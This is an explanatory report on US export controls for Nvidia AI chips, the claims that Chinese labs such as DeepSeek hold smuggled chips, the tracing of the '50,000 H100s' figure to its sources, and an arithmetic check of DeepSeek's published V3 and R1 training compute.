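# Judging claims about smuggled AI chips and hidden computing power at Chinese AI labs

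## The chips, the export rules and the main claims

AI chips, also called GPUs or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that leading labs use, and since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the fastest of them to China. Chinese labs have still released strong models. Early in 2025, DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, shook stock markets with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. A popular explanation is that restricted chips reach China anyway, in large numbers, and that DeepSeek and other labs have more computing power than they admit. Reporters, analysts, executives and officials have offered versions of this explanation since 2024, with figures ranging from single orders of a few thousand chips to national totals in the hundreds of thousands.

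The significance of any such figure depends on which chip it counts and the date, because the US government has changed its export rules almost every year and Nvidia has designed new chips to comply with them.

### The chips

Labs train models mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and each chip below is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit. The speeds are Nvidia's own figures without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the speed given in many advertisements.

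| Chip | On sale from | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Links between chips (gigabytes per second) | Legal sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 624 | 600 | Freely until autumn 2022 |
| H100 | Autumn 2022 | 1,979 | 900 | Not before January 2026; since then only by case-by-case licence |
| H800 | Early 2023 | 1,979 | 400 | Freely until October 2023 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | 296 | 900 | Freely until April 2025; under licence from July 2025 |
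| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 900 | Not before January 2026; since then only by case-by-case licence |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 4,500 | 1,800 | Never |

The four chips whose names begin with H belong to the generation that Nvidia calls Hopper. The B200 belongs to the next one, Blackwell.

An H800 computes as fast as an H100, but Nvidia gave it slower links to other chips. A large training run (the computation that produces one model) spreads the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so slower links leave them idle for longer unless engineers find ways to work around the delay. The H20 has the H100's fast links but does only about a seventh as much arithmetic per second. Its fast memory makes it much more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

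Mixtures of chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an American research group's estimate of smuggling, counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, because each A100 does about 31.5 percent of an H100's work per second. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, so an H800 counts as a full H100. The number of chips can differ widely from the number of H100e. Epoch AI counts a batch of 50,000 chips, four-fifths of them B200s, as about 111,000 H100e.

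### The rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on the speed of links between chips. The A100 and the H100 exceeded both. Nvidia then made the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had links slow enough to stay under the limit.

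In October 2023 BIS closed that route by dropping the test for links, so a chip could be controlled for its computing speed alone. The H800 had been on sale for less than a year. The same package covered more products and countries, and BIS also added two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted firms, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported.

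Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the H20, which was slow enough to pass the new test. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Trump administration extended the licence requirement to them in April 2025. The requirement blocked sales for three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that in July the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. But the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume. Reports about the Chinese market in mid-2025 often refer to the three months when the US requirement blocked sales, which gave buyers an unusually strong reason to turn to smugglers.

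President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January 2026. For the H200 and slower chips, it replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse nearly every application, with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

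The rule measures chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 times 8). The ceiling for case-by-case review is 21,000, and a B200 reaches 36,000, so Blackwell chips of that class remain under the presumption of denial.

Permission led to few deliveries at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A month later, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. According to James, the US allowed each company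 up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

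In December 2026, Chinese firms can in principle receive H200s under licence, though Nvidia is not shipping any. They cannot legally import B200s. Another rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns chips that never enter China.

### Trading, buying and renting

American export rules cover the sale of a controlled chip inside China, at least on paper, because they require a licence for a "transfer (in-country)", meaning a change of hands within one country. Chinese law does not forbid the sale, so dealers in China openly trade chips that the United States does not allow exporters to send there. This trade is called a gray market. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found plenty of sellers on three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs of their goods. The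 American offence usually happens earlier, when someone ships the chip without a licence or lies to the manufacturer about where it is going.

An H100 on sale in a Shenzhen shop in 2024 is therefore good evidence that somebody broke US law, but no evidence that the shopkeeper broke Chinese law. An A100 in the same shop may not show that anyone broke either country's law, because it could have arrived before the US controls took effect.

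Claims also tend to blur the difference between buying chips abroad and renting them. Buying has required a licence since November 2023 if the customer is a Chinese company, wherever its data centre is. BIS (2026) restated this in guidance for exporters on 31 May 2026, and Quartz (2026) explained that the requirement covers subsidiaries outside China as well as their parents inside it.

BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, until November 2026 US export controls did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries to which the chips themselves could not be shipped. A Chinese lab needed a licence to buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, but it could generally rent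 time on H100s that a Malaysian company owned, as long as neither the customer nor the purpose fell under another restriction. Nearly all the claims of 2024 and 2025 date from this period.

The November rule narrows the loophole considerably. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Perkins Coie has equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, 12 million TPP is about 760 chips, which is not much for a lab that trains large models.

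Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so the legality of past rentals may be disputed. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, or sending chips somewhere other than the destination declared to the seller or the authorities.

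### Four kinds of claim

"China is getting banned chips" can mean several things, and proof of one of them may leave the others open.

Some claims are about how many chips smugglers have brought into China in total. Much of the evidence for these totals comes from diversion cases, but a chip missing from a data centre in Southeast Asia may not have reached China. Even an accurate total would not show which companies have the chips.

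A lab's holdings are the chips it owns. Large holdings don't necessarily imply a crime, since a Chinese company could lawfully buy A100s until 2022, H800s for much of 2023 and H20s for more than a year after that. A total for "Nvidia chips" or "Hopper chips" doesn't separate these chips from the banned ones.

Chinese labs can also use computing power remotely. Epoch AI deliberately excludes computing power rented outside China from its smuggling estimate, and a count of chips in China would also miss the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent must keep abroad. A lab could therefore have plenty of computing power with few chips of its own and no smuggled ones.

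Finally, some claims are about which chips trained a particular model. A training run uses some of a lab's chips for a limited time, while the rest serve customers or run experiments. A company can therefore own tens of thousands of chips and truthfully report that it trained a model on two thousand. A speaker may also make more than one kind of claim at once. For example, an American official said both that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, the Deccan Herald reported in February 2026. Inspecting the data centre might confirm that the chips were there, but only records of the training run would show what they had been used for.

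### The claims by date

In their notes, CNAS and Epoch AI cite most of the press reports listed here. The last entry comes from *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged smuggling to China for the first time.

- July 2024: The Wall Street Journal reports more than 70 distributors of banned chips on online marketplaces.
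- August 2024: The New York Times reports a busy trade in banned chips, including one order worth $103 million.
- August 2024: The Information, a technology news site, reports a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.
- September 2024: The Financial Times quotes a Chinese start-up founder's estimate of more than 100,000 H100s in China.
- November 2024: Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis writes that DeepSeek has over 50,000 Hopper chips.
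- December 2024: DeepSeek reports that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.
- January 2025: Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, says that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s.
- March 2025: Singapore prosecutors say that a fraud case over servers involves $390 million of transactions.
- May 2025: Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says there is no evidence of AI chip diversion.
- June 2025: CNAS publishes a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.
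- June 2025: A US official tells Reuters that DeepSeek has access to large volumes of H100s.
- July 2025: The Financial Times reports that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months.
- Late 2025: Bloomberg reports a gap of tens of thousands of chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.
- December 2025: The Information reports that DeepSeek is using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model.
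- February 2026: A US official says that DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwell chips.
- By April 2026: US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.
- April 2026: Epoch AI publishes a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025.
- December 2026: Huang tells senators he believes that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

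## Tracing the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s

The best-known figure for DeepSeek's chips comes from a television interview Alexandr Wang gave to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025. His company, Scale AI, supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, and he said it had found DeepSeek's best model roughly level with the best American ones, according to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025). Asked whether Chinese labs could get Nvidia's advanced chips, he answered "yes and no". He then said, "my understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s", according to Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. Wang added that DeepSeek could not talk about the chips because they went against US export controls.

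Four days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied on X to a clip of these comments with one word, "Obviously" (McKenna, 2025, *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*).

Wang's sentence gives a number, a type of chip, an owner and a reason for secrecy. The type of chip matters most because it affects whether DeepSeek could have obtained the chips legally. Nobody could lawfully ship an H100 to China before January 2026, so 50,000 of them in DeepSeek's data centres would all have been smuggled. If the chips were H800s and H20s, all 50,000 could have been legal, and DeepSeek would have had no smuggling to hide.

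Wang's phrase "My understanding is" suggests he was passing on something he had heard or worked out. He named no source, and both Asia Times and Al Jazeera's *China's DeepSeek faces questions over claims after shaking up global tech* noted that he offered no evidence. Musk's reply shows only that he found the claim believable. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) printed the two remarks together and judged that most doubts about DeepSeek's account were speculation. It noted that there were reports of smugglers taking H100s into China, but no evidence that DeepSeek had received any.

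### Where the number came from

The figure of 50,000 was already two months old. In November 2024, after DeepSeek released a preview of its R1 reasoning model, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis posted that the company had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". He was answering people who thought DeepSeek had only 10,000 A100s. He wrote that DeepSeek's engineers were extremely good, but that they did not have many fewer chips than their competitors.

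In his post, Patel gave the number of chips and their generation, but he did not say how many were H100s or mention smuggling.

Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery wrote on 27 January that he did not know where Wang had got his information, but guessed that it came from Patel's post. The German technology site heise similarly suggested in *DeepSeek* that Wang might have misunderstood, since the H100, H800 and H20 all belong to the Hopper generation and supposedly totalled 50,000 together.

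Neither had confirmation from Wang, but someone else admitted to the same mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had also spoken of "50,000 H100's" in interviews. At the end of January he corrected himself in a footnote to his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, calling his earlier wording "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". He explained that he had assumed the reports meant H100s because the H100 was by far the best-known Hopper chip. If the head of a leading AI lab could mistake "Hopper" for "H100", Wang could easily have done so too.

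Wang's figure most likely came from Patel's post. The number is the same, Wang cited nothing else, and the chip types are easy to confuse. Wang could still have had his own evidence. Scale AI's customers included several of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips, so he could have heard the figure from someone in the industry, perhaps even from one of Patel's sources. Until someone produces a separate source, his statement is best treated as a repetition of Patel's with the chip type changed.

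By the end of January, Patel, Wang, Musk and Amodei all appeared to agree on the figure of 50,000 chips. But Musk was reacting to Wang, and Amodei was summarising press reports, so all four statements may have rested on a single body of evidence, which belonged to SemiAnalysis.

### How Amodei worded it

Amodei was more careful in the body of his essay than in his interviews. He wrote that DeepSeek reportedly had "50,000 Hopper generation chips", but that "we can't be certain it is true". He cited SemiAnalysis for the mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He thought the H800s had probably reached China before they were banned, but wrote that any H100s "must have been smuggled". He also mentioned Nvidia's statement that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules.

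Amodei becomes less cautious within a few sentences. He first writes "if DeepSeek has any" H100s, then says that some of its chips "seem very likely to have been smuggled", without giving new evidence in between. Quoting only the later sentence would make him sound much surer than he was.

Amodei also wrote that the correction "doesn't change the situation much". That is reasonable for his main point, that DeepSeek had far more chips than it used for one training run. But the correction does matter for estimating how much computing power DeepSeek had and how many of its chips were illegal, as the conversion below shows.

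### What SemiAnalysis counted

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), published by SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025, gave a fuller estimate. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, which was "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". The estimate included around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek had also ordered "many more" H20s. Retellings put the H20s at 30,000, the remainder of the 50,000. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export restrictions.

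The two firms shared these chips and, according to Patel and colleagues, kept them in more than one place and used them for financial trading, serving customers, research and training. Even if the total is right, DeepSeek's researchers may not have been able to use all the chips for AI models.

This estimate differs from the November 2024 post, in which Patel wrote that DeepSeek "has" over 50,000 Hopper chips. The January report says "around" 50,000 and describes at least some of the H20s as orders. If a substantial share of the H20s had not arrived by the end of January, DeepSeek can't have held more than 50,000 Hopper chips in November.

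SemiAnalysis disclosed little about its method. It introduces its chip counts with "we believe" and refers readers for details to its Accelerator Model, a product it sells. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that SemiAnalysis was citing anonymous industry sources. The public part of SemiAnalysis's report includes no invoices, shipping records or range of error, so outsiders can check whether the numbers add up but can't verify them.

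The authors used a stronger word, "confident", for their claim that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent more than $500 million on chips. Amodei put the price of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, and at that rate $500 million would buy about 25,000. This calculation is crude because some of the money went on A100s and the authors gave $500 million as a minimum. Still, that amount would pay for only about half of the Hopper chips they believed DeepSeek could use.

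The report's spending table also seems to have contained an error. On 1 February, Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek?* (2025) put SemiAnalysis's total for servers at $1.3 billion, but the report now gives about $1.6 billion. Its public text does not explain the difference. A spreadsheet sum that left out some of the chips could have caused it. The Hopper count was about 50,000 in both versions, so the change affects only the cost estimate. But it shows that the table was not a finished, audited account when journalists began to quote it.

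Other writers then altered the estimate as they passed it on:

- Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* wrote that the company "has a fleet of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs", which drops both the "we believe" and the orders.
- CSIS wrote that SemiAnalysis claimed to have evidence of "at least" 10,000 H100s, where the original has "about".
- heise counted the A100s too and arrived at 60,000 chips.
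- CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credited Patel with a figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, half of them H100s and half H800s.

The totals of 20,000, 50,000 and 60,000 are compatible because they count different sets of chips. The lowest leaves out the H20s, and the highest adds the A100s.

### The evidence for the H100s

The 10,000 H100s are the only part of the estimate that points directly to smuggling, and they are also among the hardest to check. In June 2025 Reuters published a report with what may be separate evidence. Three unnamed sources told the agency that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the US ban, but far fewer than 50,000, according to Asia Times. (The same report quoted a US official on DeepSeek's use of shell companies to get chips.)

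The three sources contradict Wang's number but support a weaker claim, that DeepSeek had some H100s it should not have had. "Far below 50,000" fits SemiAnalysis's 10,000, but it would fit 2,000 or 20,000 just as well. Because Reuters and SemiAnalysis both relied on anonymous people, outsiders can't tell whether they spoke to the same ones.

Nvidia disputed the story. A spokesman told Reuters that the company's review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s. The statement is about which chips DeepSeek used, so DeepSeek could still have had H100s for other work if it trained its published models on H800s.

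Thompson had a technical reason to doubt that DeepSeek had many H100s. The company's engineers had set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips, and had written very low-level code to do it. He argued that this effort only made sense for a team limited to the H800's slow links. With H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and skipped much of the work. CSIS accepted this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s, but pointed out that the company could have had other chips too. The argument is strong evidence against 50,000 H100s, because a lab with that many would have had little reason to design its main model around a weaker chip. It is much weaker evidence against 10,000, particularly if some arrived late or High-Flyer used them for trading.

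An earlier estimate for the whole country also makes Wang's number hard to believe. In September 2024, a start-up founder suggested to the Financial Times a figure of 100,000 H100s in China. If the true total was little more than that, Wang's claim would mean that nearly half of them belonged to a single company, which had about 150 employees by SemiAnalysis's count. The founder's figure was a guess, so this is only a rough check.

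### Converting the stock

The table converts SemiAnalysis's estimate into H100-equivalents, using the 8-bit speeds given earlier. It also shows the best public support for each line.

| Chip | Reported number | H100e per chip | Total H100e | Best public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | Anonymous sources; disputed by Nvidia |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | DeepSeek's own paper, for 2,048 of them |
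| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 | SemiAnalysis's estimate, with an unknown share on order |
| A100 | 10,000 | 0.315 | 3,150 | Public statement by DeepSeek's founder |
| All | 60,000 | | 27,650 | |

The whole stock comes to roughly 28,000 H100e. Wang's 50,000 H100s plus the same A100s would come to about 53,000 H100e, nearly twice as much. The H20s are half of all the chips but provide only about a sixth of the computing power, so whether they had arrived by January 2025 affects the chip count much more than the H100e total.

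Measuring this stock in H100e overstates the value of the H800s for large training runs and understates the value of the H20s for running finished models. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek ran models more efficiently on H20s because of their faster and larger memory. The 30,000 H20s therefore deserve more weight than the table gives them when estimating how many customers DeepSeek could serve.

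The choice between "Hopper" and "H100" matters more for the legal question. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the controls existed, Sherwood News thought DeepSeek had probably bought its H800s while they were legal, and H20s were still legal. The 10,000 H100s are therefore the only chips whose presence in China would by itself imply a breach of the rules, and Wang's claim puts their number at 50,000.

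"Access" to even those 10,000 H100s does not necessarily show a breach of export controls, because SemiAnalysis did not say that DeepSeek owned every chip in its count, and renting H100s abroad was generally legal at the time. Renting probably explains little of the total, though, since SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. H800s would also be evidence of a breach if a supplier had shipped them after October 2023, but SemiAnalysis gave no delivery dates.

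The conversion also weakens a comparison in Amodei's essay. He wrote that xAI's Colossus cluster had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek's 50,000 Hoppers, and concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained by computing power than American labs. Colossus had 100,000 H100s, according to Sherwood News. DeepSeek's Hopper chips come to 24,500 H100e, so Colossus was about four times as large. DeepSeek was still well equipped, but the gap was wider than the chip count suggests.

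A sceptic could also count only the chips that DeepSeek and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, have acknowledged. Liang has said that the company owns 10,000 A100s, and DeepSeek's paper on the V3 model describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Together these make about 5,200 H100e. This is a minimum, since DeepSeek did not have to list everything it owned. The evidence for the other 22,000 or so H100e comes from SemiAnalysis and its sources.

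### What the speakers stood to gain

Wang had commercial and political reasons to make the claim. Scale AI earned its money from American labs that spent heavily on training data, and DeepSeek's apparent success on a small budget raised doubts about that spending. Palazzolo posed the question in the headline *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* If DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, expensive methods would still look necessary. Wang had also been campaigning on the rivalry with China. In the same interview, he called it an "AI war" and mentioned his company's full-page advertisement in The Washington Post, according to GoTranscript's transcript.

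Musk was in a similar position. He had built Colossus and planned to expand it to a million chips, which would look wasteful if a couple of thousand slower chips were enough.

Amodei's correction was honest, but it also suited his interests. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before his essay. He wanted to show that the controls were working, and argued that without them DeepSeek would probably have had "a full fleet of top-of-the-line H100's". Fifty thousand smuggled H100s would have weakened that argument. The mixed stock suited him better because it included H20s, which he thought the government should ban next.

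SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres, and its website lists investors among the intended buyers of its models. A surprising figure about such a widely discussed company was good advertising, and the report sent readers who wanted the details to a paid product. On the other hand, customers who invest based on SemiAnalysis's numbers will eventually notice if those numbers are wrong. The firm also deserves some extra credit for publicly rejecting the "50,000 H100" version, because that exaggeration had made its own estimate famous.

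None of these interests shows that a claim is false. Almost everyone who knows much about DeepSeek's chips sells chips, competes with DeepSeek, advises investors or works on the export rules, so ignoring everyone with an interest would leave hardly any sources. Wang had the same motives when he said that DeepSeek's model was about as good as the best American ones, and he was largely right. Anyone could check that claim by testing the model, but because nobody could inspect the chips, his claim about them depends on a source he never named.

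Nvidia and DeepSeek also had a stake in whether people believed the claim. Nvidia could expect tighter controls if its banned chips turned up at a famous Chinese lab. CSIS observed that if DeepSeek admitted to training on H100s in its own data centre, it would be confessing to activity illegal under US law. DeepSeek therefore had a reason to conceal any H100s it had, so its published figures deserve as much scrutiny as Wang's.

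## Checking DeepSeek's published training figures

Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's data centres, but they can check whether its published figures are consistent with each other. How much arithmetic it takes to train a model depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of text it learns from, and every chip has a known top speed. If a lab reports too few chip-hours for the model it released, its figures imply that the chips ran faster than they can.

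### The V3 run

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reports training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and measures the work in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour).

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

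In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Context extension prepares it for longer documents, and post-training makes its answers more useful.

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek described the cluster as its own, so $5.576 million is what renting the chips for the same time would have cost at that price. The Next Platform noted in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* that $2 might not be the going rate in China. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for similar estimates, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

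DeepSeek said that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, engineers remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes.) The table also omits salaries and the price of the chips. V3's post-training also drew on an internal model from the R1 series, which would have taken far more than 5,000 GPU-hours to train.

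### Working the sum

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. It is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per active parameter for each token, with two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

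- Total computation: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Per GPU-hour of pre-training: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2.664 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- Per chip per second: 1.2 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 340 trillion FLOP.

An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at about 35 percent of their 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of their 8-bit peak, a measure engineers call utilisation.

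In training V3, DeepSeek did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit but kept attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and several other components in higher precision. The fairest ceiling is therefore somewhere between the 8-bit and higher-precision peaks. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* similarly argues that partial 8-bit training gains less than the twofold improvement one might expect.

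Even at the full 8-bit speed, pre-training would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek reported nearly six times as many.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a computer architecture conference paper by DeepSeek's engineers, later reported a measured speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the figure in the table. The engineers put utilisation at 38.9 percent of the 16-bit peak. This is higher than the 35 percent from the rule of thumb because they counted 250 billion operations per token, including attention, instead of 222 billion.

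Both papers come from DeepSeek, so the match isn't independent confirmation. But the engineers gave the speed to compare two ways of wiring the cluster, not to defend the cost of V3.

### How V3 compares with other runs

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the best-known outside check, reached the same figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and concluded that "there's no evidence they are underreporting costs". If anything, the reported GPU-hours looked high for a model of this design.

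Epoch AI gives V3's utilisation as 23 percent, rather than the 17 percent above, because it assumed a slower version of the H800, a plug-in card with an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second. DeepSeek said that its servers used NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast connections between chips, which suggests the faster version. The Next Platform also presumed that version, and the engineers' own percentages work out to a 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion.

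For comparison, the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model took a million A100 GPU-hours to train on 1.4 trillion tokens, at about 45 percent utilisation, according to the start-up Ceramic AI. Multiplying V3's active parameters by its training tokens gives about six times the Llama figure, so V3 would have needed about 6 million A100-hours. An H800 is a little over three times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so that equals 1.9 million H800-hours. DeepSeek reported 40 percent more than that, even though it did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

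Denain and Wu assume that labs reach 15 to 35 percent when they pre-train models on H800s. V3 falls within that range on either measure, though it is at the top when measured against the 16-bit peak.

The test has to cover communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed, because the H800's weakness is its links. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 specialised sub-networks ("experts"), most of which are on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens out could alone take 11 days over the network between servers. With the return trips and the second half of each training step added, communication could take longer than the reported length of the whole run.

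DeepSeek sent each token to no more than four servers and sent the outgoing data in 8-bit form, which together would cut Epoch AI's figure of 11 days to about three. It also scheduled most transfers while the chips were calculating. Zhao and colleagues timed a training step at 19.9 seconds, including about two seconds when the chips were idle, waiting for work from other chips.

DeepSeek could therefore have completed the reported training run on H800s. Ted Mortonson, a technology strategist at the investment bank Baird, told McKenna in January 2025 that he doubted DeepSeek could have built its model with those chips. But the run required only an ordinary computing speed, and DeepSeek has described in detail how it coped with the slow links between chips.

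### What the check can't catch

Outsiders can confirm the model's size because DeepSeek released it for anyone to download. Epoch AI used the model's configuration file to count about 653 billion parameters in the experts alone, which fits a total of 671 billion.

The number of training tokens can't be determined from the model in the same way. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as much text in the reported GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at nearly 70 percent of their 16-bit peak, far above the 45 percent reported for Llama. DeepSeek almost certainly couldn't have hidden that much training text without also hiding chip time. But it could have understated both figures together, and they would still be consistent with each other.

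Some people suspected this because V3 seemed too good for its budget. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train and did much worse on standard tests. Epoch AI attributed the gap mainly to V3's better design. The training data may also have helped. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not add them deliberately. Given these explanations, V3's quality is weak evidence that DeepSeek used extra chips.

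The H800 and H100 compute at the same speed, so the sum can't show which one DeepSeek used either. Their link speeds do differ. DeepSeek gave the usable NVLink speed inside its servers as 160 gigabytes per second. An H800's links carry 200 in each direction (400 in total), so 160 is about what an engineer would expect to get. An H100's links carry 450 in each direction. DeepSeek's figure fits Ben Thompson's argument that the design makes sense only for a lab working around slow links. The figure is self-reported, but to fake it the company would have had to keep up the pretence through two long engineering papers.

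### The R1 run

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3. Its January 2025 paper on R1 gave no hardware or cost figures. DeepSeek published those in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

| Step | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s, about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
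| Creating fine-tuning data | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s, about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero was a preliminary model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted questions, a program scored its answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. R1 went through several further stages. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* mentions only the 80 hours and omits the longest step in the table.

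The method for checking V3's figures needs some changes for R1-Zero, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time. The time this takes is also a useful check. According to the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each. The chips generated 8,192 answers per round, enough for 16 steps, so training took 650 rounds. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens before step 8,200 and 65,536 after it.

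Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, the longest permitted answer would take 11 minutes in the early training steps and 22 minutes in the later ones. Even if every batch had included an answer that long, all 650 batches would have taken about 143 hours. DeepSeek reported 198 hours, which leaves time for scoring the answers and updating the model.

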